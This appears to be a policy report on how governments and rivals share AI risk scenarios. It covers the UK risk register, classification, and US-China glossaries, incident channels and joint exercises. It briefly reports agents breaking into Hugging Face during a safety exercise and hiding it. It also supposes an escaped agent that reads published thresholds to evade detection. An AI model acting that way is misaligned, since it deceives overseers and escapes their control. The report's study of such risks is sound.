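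The US Federal Reserve gave its mandate as the reason for leaving the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), whose climate scenarios many bank supervisors use. In a two-sentence notice on 17 January 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) said that the network had taken on issues "outside of the Board's statutory mandate", but didn't name them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced four days later that it was leaving for the same reason. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) expected the other US members to follow.

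The law probably wasn't the only reason the Fed left. It had joined in December 2020, shortly after Joe Biden's election, and Republicans in Congress had always said that membership overstepped its mandate, according to Banking Exchange's *The Federal Reserve to Pull Out of Climate Coalition*. It left three days before Donald Trump's inauguration, by a vote of five to none with two abstentions, according to Yung, in *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*. The timing suggests that politics also influenced how the board interpreted its mandate, although the network may have moved away from bank supervision, since one of its aims is to mobilise private finance for a greener economy. A shared scenario set on a controversial subject could lose members in the same way after an election.

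The Fed's notice didn't mention the scenarios, although BusinessWorld's *Global central banks’ green push hits hurdle as Federal Reserve drops out* lists them among the network's main products. Estimating losses on bank loans is close to a supervisor's ordinary work, and in 2023 the Fed asked six large American banks to estimate theirs using two of the network's scenarios. The Fed could do so again because the scenarios are public, but it no longer helps design them. The network has continued without the two agencies and has grown slightly.

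AI scenarios are more likely to exceed an institution's legal mandate because each one covers so many subjects. A central bank could easily justify planning for the unemployment in GO-Science's Transformation Economy, but legislators might ask why it was planning for the rogue AI in Take-Off. The UN's scientific panel on AI covers only non-military matters, so it couldn't take up Hypercompetition, the Canadian scenario in which the main danger is war. In the European Union, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, so the European Commission could test its labour policy against Take-Off but would have a weaker claim to plan the military response.

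Governments could publish a scenario set as separate modules on jobs, cybersecurity and defence, so that each body could adopt the modules within its mandate. But a central bank using only the jobs module might overlook a cyberattack that closes the banks.

So far, AI scenarios have mostly avoided mandate disputes because no one has been asked to adopt them. GO-Science's set isn't government policy, and the OECD's trajectories aren't the official view of its members. Anyone may translate or adapt the OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues, as long as an adaptation carries a similar disclaimer. A ministry can therefore copy the whole Progress Accelerates scenario, but it can't tell its finance minister that 38 governments consider it plausible. The disclaimer probably made it easier to publish a scenario in which AI surpasses people, since no government had to approve it, but it also leaves governments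 with no obligation to act on the scenario.

### What the UK's risk assessment leaves out

Britain also has a much more official set of scenarios, the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version. Each risk belongs to a department, which estimates its likelihood and impact, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains. The department assesses a "reasonable worst case", meaning the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), Cabinet Office officials send departments a spreadsheet for their estimates. The government then bases its government-wide planning assumptions on consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services.

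Some AI scenarios are too far in the future for this process. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the assessment for leaving out emerging risks more than two years away. This limit applied to all risks when a UK House of Lords committee examined it in 2021 for *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning, defended the limit, arguing that risks become more uncertain over longer periods, but Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer".

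The government has since relaxed the rule. Officials now look two years ahead for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, and five years ahead for the rest, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). An early version of the assessment looked 20 years ahead, according to the government's *National Security Risk Assessment* fact sheet, so officials could presumably extend the horizon again.

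The new rule is hard to apply to AI, because it isn't obvious whether an agent that attacks a hospital without anyone's instructions is malicious. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1.5 per cent a year. That comes to about 3 per cent over two years, which scores 3 out of 5 for likelihood, and about 7 per cent over five years, which scores 4. The same incident would therefore score higher if officials decided that nobody had intended it.

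Mengesha and colleagues also make a much less important objection, that the assessment excludes risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. A risk at that minimum would have a likelihood of 0.005 per cent over five years, well within the lowest likelihood score in the 2026 register, which covers everything under 0.2 per cent. If an official thought there was a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade, that estimate would be about a hundred times the minimum.

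Credible estimates are hard to produce in the first place. The Lords committee warned that estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for malicious risks with little data. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, drew on twelve interviews with civil servants and concluded that the assessment didn't sufficiently explore emerging risks or risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

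A reasonable worst case can also be badly wrong. The 2017 register's worst case for a new infectious disease, such as a novel coronavirus, was several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 deaths. By November 2021 the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19. The 2026 register assumes that up to half the population could fall ill from an unknown disease, but the government changed its assumption after a pandemic had shown the old one to be wrong.

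The way officials classify AI may be the biggest obstacle. The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that does damage gradually over many years, and assesses it separately from sudden emergencies. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. This classification suits gradual job losses but not an AI agent that disables hospitals overnight. Departments must still consider how AI could worsen emergencies on the government's risk register, such as cyberattacks. The science ministry includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI in its own separate risk register, according to Jarvis's answer in Parallel Parliament.

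An incident that crosses several mandates may therefore have no obvious owner. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led a review of 23 British capabilities for responding to emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues consider it the only current way to prepare the UK for a sudden AI crisis, but they found no body responsible for working out what such a crisis would require across departments. Even making one department responsible doesn't ensure that others prepare. The health department was responsible for pandemic planning before COVID-19, and Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, told the Lords committee that some other departments had done almost none.

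### What a detailed scenario gives away

Suppose British officials write a classified scenario for October 2028 in which someone steals an unreleased AI model, and an agent built on it shuts down the computers of 30 hospitals. To plan a response, the officials include several details they wouldn't want an opponent to read.

The company that built the model has told the government in confidence that the model can run a month-long hacking campaign alone. Competitors would like to know this, and the company might share fewer test results in future if the information leaked. An ally has intercepted messages suggesting that a rival state has the stolen copy. If the rival learned of the interception, it could work out which of its communications were insecure and stop using them.

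The scenario also describes a weak point. All 30 hospitals keep their backups with one supplier, and they can work on paper for only nine days. Ministers would disconnect the data centres running the agent once hospitals had been offline for six hours. An attacker who knew this threshold could stop each attack after five hours.

Planners also assume that the country has five specialist repair teams and that each team needs three days to restore one hospital. The teams can therefore restore 15 hospitals in the nine days that hospitals can cope on paper. An attacker who read the scenario would know that hitting more than 15 at once would leave some without computers after that.

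Mengesha and colleagues accept that listing the capabilities a crisis requires shows where governments are weak, but they think the benefits outweigh this risk. Their scenarios come from published sources, and they argue that an adversary could infer the gaps anyway. Their argument is convincing for their own library, which covers only what a government would need. The hospital scenario also includes what the government has, and an outsider couldn't easily guess that it has five teams instead of twelve.

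### Who may pass a scenario on

Classification determines who may read the scenario. Britain has three levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret, and officials mark material at the lowest level Official-Sensitive if it needs extra care. Readers of material at the two higher levels need both security clearance and a work reason to see it, so clearance alone wouldn't let a fisheries official read the hospital scenario.

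Under originator control, whoever produces a piece of classified information controls its further release, even after sharing it. The United States has a special marking for such material, and NATO members need the originator's consent before they release information outside the alliance. If a scenario included intercepted messages supplied by the United States, British officials would have to ask Washington before sharing that part with Japan.

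Governments take this rule seriously. In 2010 an English court ordered the publication of seven paragraphs based on American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. A US court had already made similar facts public, but the British government had fought the order because it feared that the United States would share less intelligence in future. Parliament later restricted such disclosures.

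The more sources a scenario uses, the harder it is to share. If four originators each have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to its release, and decide independently, the chance that all four agree is 41 per cent (0.8⁴). Scenario writers can reduce this problem by putting each secret in a separate, removable paragraph. Intelligence agencies do something similar when they write a less sensitive summary of a report for wider circulation.

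Allies find sharing easier because they have security agreements, recognise each other's clearances and usually want each other's defences to work, whereas a rival that learned of a weak point could use it to plan an attack. But allies also compete commercially. The French government might be a trusted partner against hackers and still be an awkward recipient of an American company's test results, because France has its own AI companies.

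### What each version is still good for

The officials now prepare a version of the hospital scenario for allies and another for the public.

| | Classified version | Allied version | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI model** | The company's test results | A general description of its abilities | An AI agent |
| **Culprit** | A named state, with the evidence | Removed unless the originator agrees | Removed |
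| **Hospitals** | 30, with one backup supplier and nine days on paper | 30 | "Several" |
| **Threshold** | Data centres disconnected after six hours | Data centres may go offline at short notice | Ministers have emergency powers |
| **Repair teams** | Five available, ten needed | Britain asks for five | Removed |

The health department and the security agencies can use the classified version to discover that Britain is five teams short, agree on who would order the data centres offline, and find the money for more teams. But this works only if the people who would have to respond can read that version.

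British emergency planners have often lacked that access. In 2021 local planning groups received the Official-Sensitive version of the national assessment on paper, and some had to copy its contents into their own templates by hand. Fiona Twycross, who chaired London's group, told the Lords committee that officials had "locked down" the document "prohibitively". A Welsh official also wanted more information, because the Welsh Government has many of the powers needed in a crisis. Some members of a partnership that checked the assessment of natural hazards lacked the clearance to review all of it. Secrecy can therefore prevent departments and local services from understanding each other even when no foreign government is involved.

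The allied version allows less planning, but probably enough for mutual aid. Canada could promise five repair teams without knowing why Britain needs five. The two governments could also exchange emergency contacts and check whose laws would let them disconnect a server. But Canada couldn't check Britain's estimate, and if the Netherlands and Denmark had asked for the same five teams, the allies might not notice until the attack. To catch such overlaps, allies would need to compare their requests, which are less sensitive than the reasons for them.

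NATO's defence planning is broadly similar. Planners estimate what forces the alliance would need in different situations, divide the requirements among its members and review their progress. Members don't have to show each other all their national plans, though many of the targets are secret. An AI version could give each ally a target, such as a number of repair teams or a maximum time for disconnecting a data centre, but it would need a central staff that every government trusted with its figures.

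The public version can't reveal the shortage and its results are modest, but it is the only version that every hospital can use. Hospitals can use it to practise working on paper and ask where their backups are. Members of Parliament can ask whether ministers have the power to disconnect a data centre. Foreign governments can agree to name a contact for such incidents, which requires no secrets.

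### Remedies and their costs

Publishing one version and keeping another secret has worked fairly well in Britain. The Lords committee read the Official-Sensitive assessment in 2021 and concluded that much of it didn't need to be secret. The 2023 public register was the first to match the structure and method of the classified assessment, and the Cabinet Office (2023) said it had left out highly sensitive information in only a few cases. The 2026 register contains 95 risks and scenarios, some with specific planning figures, so the government evidently believes it can safely publish many of its assumptions.

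The 2026 guide says that the register leaves out some highly sensitive areas, but the public can't tell how important the omissions are. A hospital manager who doesn't find an AI emergency in the register can't know whether officials consider it unlikely, classify it as a chronic risk or plan for it in secret. The two versions can also diverge, leaving local services and ministers to plan from different figures.

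David Blagden, a security researcher at the University of Exeter, told the Lords committee that secrecy is easier to justify for malicious risks than for others. Unlike an attacker, a flood can't adapt to what the register says. This distinction only partly holds for AI, because an agent that had escaped human control might be able to read a published threshold and stay below it. Governments could still publish the general scenario and keep the exact threshold secret.

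The Ottawa workshop used the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants from identifying speakers. This lets an official admit to a doubt without embarrassing a minister, but it does not permit anyone to disclose classified information. In the hospital scenario, an official could say that the government seems unprepared but not that it has only five repair teams.

Fictional countries can make an exercise less offensive to real ones. The US Army trains against an invented country called Donovia, which most participants can recognise as Russia. This works well for practising decisions but is less useful for AI, because only a few countries have leading AI companies or make advanced chips. Everyone will recognise those countries unless the writers change these facts, and then the exercise can no longer show whether real governments have the power to act. An invented country has no actual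 laws that officials can check to find out, for example, whether a minister may disconnect a data centre.

Authors outside government can name real countries and describe failures that officials would rather not discuss, and governments can disown the result. But these authors lack access to classified information. Suppose a think tank writes that hospitals could run on paper records for a month. An official who knows they could last only nine days can't correct the mistake without revealing the real figure, so other governments may plan around the wrong one. Authors with security clearance could avoid such errors, but they would need permission to publish.

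None of these remedies is enough alone, but they can be combined. Outside authors could write a public scenario with real countries in it, and each government could add its own secret annex. Allies could then exchange the parts of their annexes that concern requests for help. This would be slower than sending everyone one finished set, but fewer people would need to see each secret.

### What the AI institutes share

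The international network of AI safety and security institutes seems a plausible place to exchange AI scenarios. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are mostly public bodies with technical staff, and some test advanced models before release.

The network's published work is mainly about testing. In 2025, its members jointly tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber risks, partly to learn how differences in method affect results. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which fits this narrower focus. It doesn't appear to have published a shared scenario set, though its members may discuss scenarios in private.

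Individual members do work on scenarios. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, worked on GO-Science's 2026 set. The US institute has a narrower role. Since the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it has focused on standards, testing and national security risks, so a scenario about mass unemployment would not fit its work well.

Test methods are easier to share than scenarios. Two institutes can agree on how to measure the length of the hacking tasks an agent completes, and neither has to reveal how many repair teams its hospitals have. However, a detailed test for help with biological weapons could itself be dangerous to publish.

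The network could still make shared scenarios more useful by measuring their signposts. If its members agreed on how to test whether an agent can run a month-long hacking campaign, governments could watch for the same result while keeping their own thresholds secret. A positive test might lead Britain to train more repair teams and Canada to warn its hospitals. Neither would have to share its plan for the other to know what had prompted the change.

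## What the United States and China have managed to share

The United States and China treat each other as their main rival in AI and lack the kind of security agreements that help allies share scenarios. They have still shared some definitions and an exercise about two invented countries, and have promised to warn each other of AI incidents. They don't appear to have shared a scenario set.

### Two glossaries instead of one

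In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing started a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). According to Brookings (2025), participants realised early on that they lacked shared definitions of key AI terms, which kept them from understanding each other's views precisely.

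The American and Chinese teams wrote two glossaries rather than a common one. They discussed their first six terms at the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared what each government's agencies had published instead of looking for a lowest common denominator. A single definition would have had to be vague enough to suit both sides, so it would have hidden the differences they were trying to find. The experts also had no power to change either army's vocabulary.

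Each team published its glossary in August 2024, and neither is official. In February 2025 the teams proposed 20 terms on AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

The two sides' definitions of autonomous weapons show why this work was necessary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines an autonomous weapon as one that chooses and attacks its own targets after someone has switched it on, with no more human input. Weapons that an operator can override also count.

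Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) quotes a Chinese government paper that divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that people can't predict. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control, lets people intervene at any time, and obeys the laws of war.

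The table applies both glossaries to three hypothetical armed drones that choose their own targets.

| Drone | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks only radar stations; its operator can call it off** | Autonomous | Acceptable, if its use is lawful |
| **Attacks only radar stations; nobody can call it off** | Autonomous | In neither category |
| **Attacks anything, keeps learning and can't be stopped** | Autonomous | Unacceptable |

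If the two presidents promised to ban autonomous weapons, American officials might think they had given up all three drones, while Chinese officials might think they had given up only the last. Few armies would want that one anyway, because it could attack their own troops. Each government could then keep its promise as it understood it and accuse the other of cheating. Officials who had read both glossaries would notice the problem before anyone signed, but would still have to decide what to do about the second drone.

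Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, has taken part in Track 2 talks with Chinese experts. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, he says the two sides were "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons and understood their differences only after both had put their views in writing.

The American experts define a catastrophic risk partly as one that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, which is about 68 million people in the United States and 280 million in China. A pandemic that killed ten million people in either country would not qualify unless it also made half of the country's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Two officials who agreed to exchange scenarios about "catastrophic" AI might therefore never discuss such a pandemic.

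### Green-Land and Blue-Land

Shared definitions don't tell officials what to do when something goes wrong. In May 2024 a former senior US official told DefenseScoop about a tabletop exercise from the Track 2 talks that Shanahan had joined. In the exercise, a weapon belonging to one of two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The strike was unintended and resulted from an algorithm's mistake.

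The American participants wanted to show that broad principles wouldn't be enough in a real crisis. The players quickly saw that, with relations between the United States and China so tense, nobody would believe the death was an accident. A government could hope to prove it only if it had already done a lot of work on safety standards and openness about its technology. The former official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", but DefenseScoop quotes no Chinese participant, so we know only how the Americans saw it.

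The talks became more specific. Participants worked on guidelines for testing AI weapons and for investigating accidents, since neither country would let the other's investigators examine its military. They also found how widely they could disagree once they put numbers on safety. When a Chinese official suggested a "75% safety level", the Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable. The official asked whether the accident would kill one American. He may have been joking, but the two delegations could have endorsed "safe" weapons for years without discussing how much risk each would accept.

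Invented countries suited this exercise, despite having no real laws, because the players were testing whether anyone would believe a claim.

It is hard to tell how much the unofficial talks influenced governments. One participant credits them with getting AI onto the agenda when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023. By April 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The timing is consistent with the talks having influenced the two leaders, but *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests that each government already favored the principle for its own reasons.

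### What the governments agreed in 2026

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander call them a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks as a pillar of the wider relationship, similar to earlier climate dialogues. The two governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years.

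They agreed to resume it when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and reached further understandings at two more meetings that year. Their accounts of all three meetings differ.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | Talks on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | A dialogue between the two governments on AI |
| **Washington, September** | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a channel for incidents, and an agreement to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for incidents |
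| **Shenzhen, November** | Humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI | Xi said that the two countries should keep AI under human control |

aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that after the May meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. The talks took about 18 weeks to begin. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the two countries' trade talks, established the dialogue and held its first session during trade consultations on 20–23 September.

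The leaders endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel later that week. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), says that they also agreed on the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of results, uses "AI" throughout and doesn't mention a change of name. The two texts otherwise describe the dialogue in nearly the same words, so the disagreement over the name probably won't stop anyone from attending.

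The American name is also confusing for anyone who uses scenarios. The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, not only for the vastly superhuman systems in the Canadian set, so an "SI incident" could involve a fairly ordinary program. A Canadian official who heard that the two powers had opened a channel for superintelligence incidents might think the Rogue ASI scenario had begun.

In a November speech before travelling to China, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also described the channel as a direct way to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. China wants the talks to cover more than risks. In October its top diplomat, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss global rules and standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top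 diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin put their names to a declaration that day that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders thus put an old formula about nuclear weapons in writing, but not the new one about AI.

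The unwritten agreement is also vague about which military decisions should involve a human. In the same interview, Bessent said that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A drone strike on one radar station is a military decision but probably not a major operation, so it is unclear whether the agreement covers it.

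The word "involved" is also unclear. The Chinese experts in the Track 2 dialogue say meaningful human control requires a person to confirm the action at critical points, such as just before a strike. The American experts say it requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Someone who knowingly launches a radar-hunting drone into a particular area might meet the American description but not the Chinese one. The glossaries could help officials write the agreement down, if both governments wanted to.

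### What the incident channel still lacks

Neither government appears to have published a list of incidents that would require a call. Experts quoted by VOA differ on what should be on it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes unexpected behaviour during AI research as well as deliberate attacks.

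Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese server during a test, copies some files and leaves without damaging anything. Washington would call Beijing under Triolo's trigger, but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold could also produce many calls. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Officials would have to decide in advance whether to report a case like that as one incident or hundreds.

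Triolo says that each government also needs a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A government can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. California already requires such reports, but a company's report to the state doesn't automatically lead to a call to Beijing.

Delays add up. Suppose an escaped American AI agent disables a hospital in Guangzhou. The company takes six hours to notice and another 24 to report the incident, and officials then spend 12 hours working out who may contact China. If Chinese officials decide after 12 hours that this was an attack, the warning arrives 30 hours too late, at hour 42.

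Deciding who makes the call is difficult because the people who understand AI failures are often not the people with authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this gap in both countries and names at least nine parts of the US government that could contribute. Treasury Secretary Bessent can get the president's attention, but a finance ministry isn't an obvious place to receive a midnight report about a runaway agent. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the AI safety institutes.

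*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommends starting with named emergency contacts at the relevant agencies. Like an if-then commitment, this doesn't require the two countries to agree on what 2030 will look like. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled partly on an existing forum on the two militaries' activities at sea. The contacts would then already know each other when they had to discuss a real incident.

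### Who would write the scenario

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, also wants the two countries to hold "joint or parallel scenario exercises", particularly on system failure and misinterpretation. *Beyond the AI Race* (Xiao) argues that one government may mistake another's technical failure for a deliberate attack, and that AI leaves less time to find out. The Green-Land exercise centred on the same problem. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao suggests breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps to find the risks in each.

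Some Americans want similar work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

Who writes a scenario would be a sensitive question. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, writes that China won't accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defines for assessing risks or reviewing technology. *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026) doesn't discuss scenario sets, but Cai's objection would apply to a set written in Washington, and perhaps to the British set too. Cai does accept shared terms for risks and exchanges on testing methods, as long as nobody uses safety as a pretext to inspect Chinese models or training data.

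Cai's concern has some basis. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, wants the talks to produce safety agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. But China could also do more to shape the talks. Xiao points out that Beijing hasn't published a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to propose many of the topics.

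Other Americans doubt that much is possible. McGuire said that September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. MacCarthy and Schonander want both sides to share technical practices without bargaining over them. They adopt the idea of "parallel" discussions and actions from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which neither country makes its safety measures depend on the other's. A parallel exercise would fit this approach well.

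The experts also disagree about where to begin. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers military AI the most tractable subject because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. Sun sees more room for cooperation on non-military subjects, since nuclear weapons are too sensitive for much openness. A scenario in which an AI accidentally attacks a hospital may be a good compromise. It involves no weapons, and Cai, Chan, and MacCarthy and Schonander all list harm to critical infrastructure as a subject worth discussing.

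### Joint or parallel exercises

In a joint exercise, people from both countries respond to one scenario together. In parallel exercises, each country works through the same scenario at home, and the two then exchange some of their results. The two formats would teach them different things about the Guangzhou hospital.

| | Joint exercise | Parallel exercises |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | Officials or experts from both countries | Each country's own officials |
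| **What it reveals** | How each side interprets the other's messages | Gaps in each country's laws, staffing and reporting |
| **What may stay hidden** | Real capabilities and plans, since a rival is in the room | Any result that a government chooses not to share |
| **What it can settle** | What a warning should contain | Who must report, who makes the call and how quickly |

Parallel exercises would let each government use its own classified information without sharing it. Washington might find that it needs 42 hours to send a warning, while Beijing might find that it would start blocking American cloud services after 12 hours. If they exchanged only those two figures, they would see that China would retaliate before the warning arrived. Washington wouldn't have to explain which agency was slow, and Beijing wouldn't have to reveal how it would block the services. Washington could then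 decide how to send its warning sooner, and Beijing could decide how to allow more time.

But the governments might not want to exchange even those figures, because an attacker could use them. Each government could also share flattering results that the other couldn't easily check. And parallel exercises wouldn't show how Chinese officials would react to a real message saying "this was an accident."

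Suppose that in a joint exercise the American players send only a denial, and the Chinese players ask for the agent's activity logs. The Americans refuse because the logs would reveal too much about an unreleased model. The players might settle on a shorter message that gives the time of the first alarm, the internet addresses the agent is using and a way to block it. Experts could work this out in a Track 2 exercise, but the two governments would have to adopt it before a real hospital could benefit.

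A message with instructions for blocking the attack would be more convincing than a denial because it would help China stop the attack, which a real attacker wouldn't want. Suppose Chinese officials think there is an even chance that the attack was deliberate. They would learn almost nothing from a bare denial, since a guilty government would send one too. But suppose an innocent government would send useful blocking instructions 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one only 10 per cent. After receiving instructions that work, Chinese officials should lower their estimate from 50 to about 11 per cent (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40)). These percentages are invented, but a joint exercise could help the two sides find out which evidence would change their minds.
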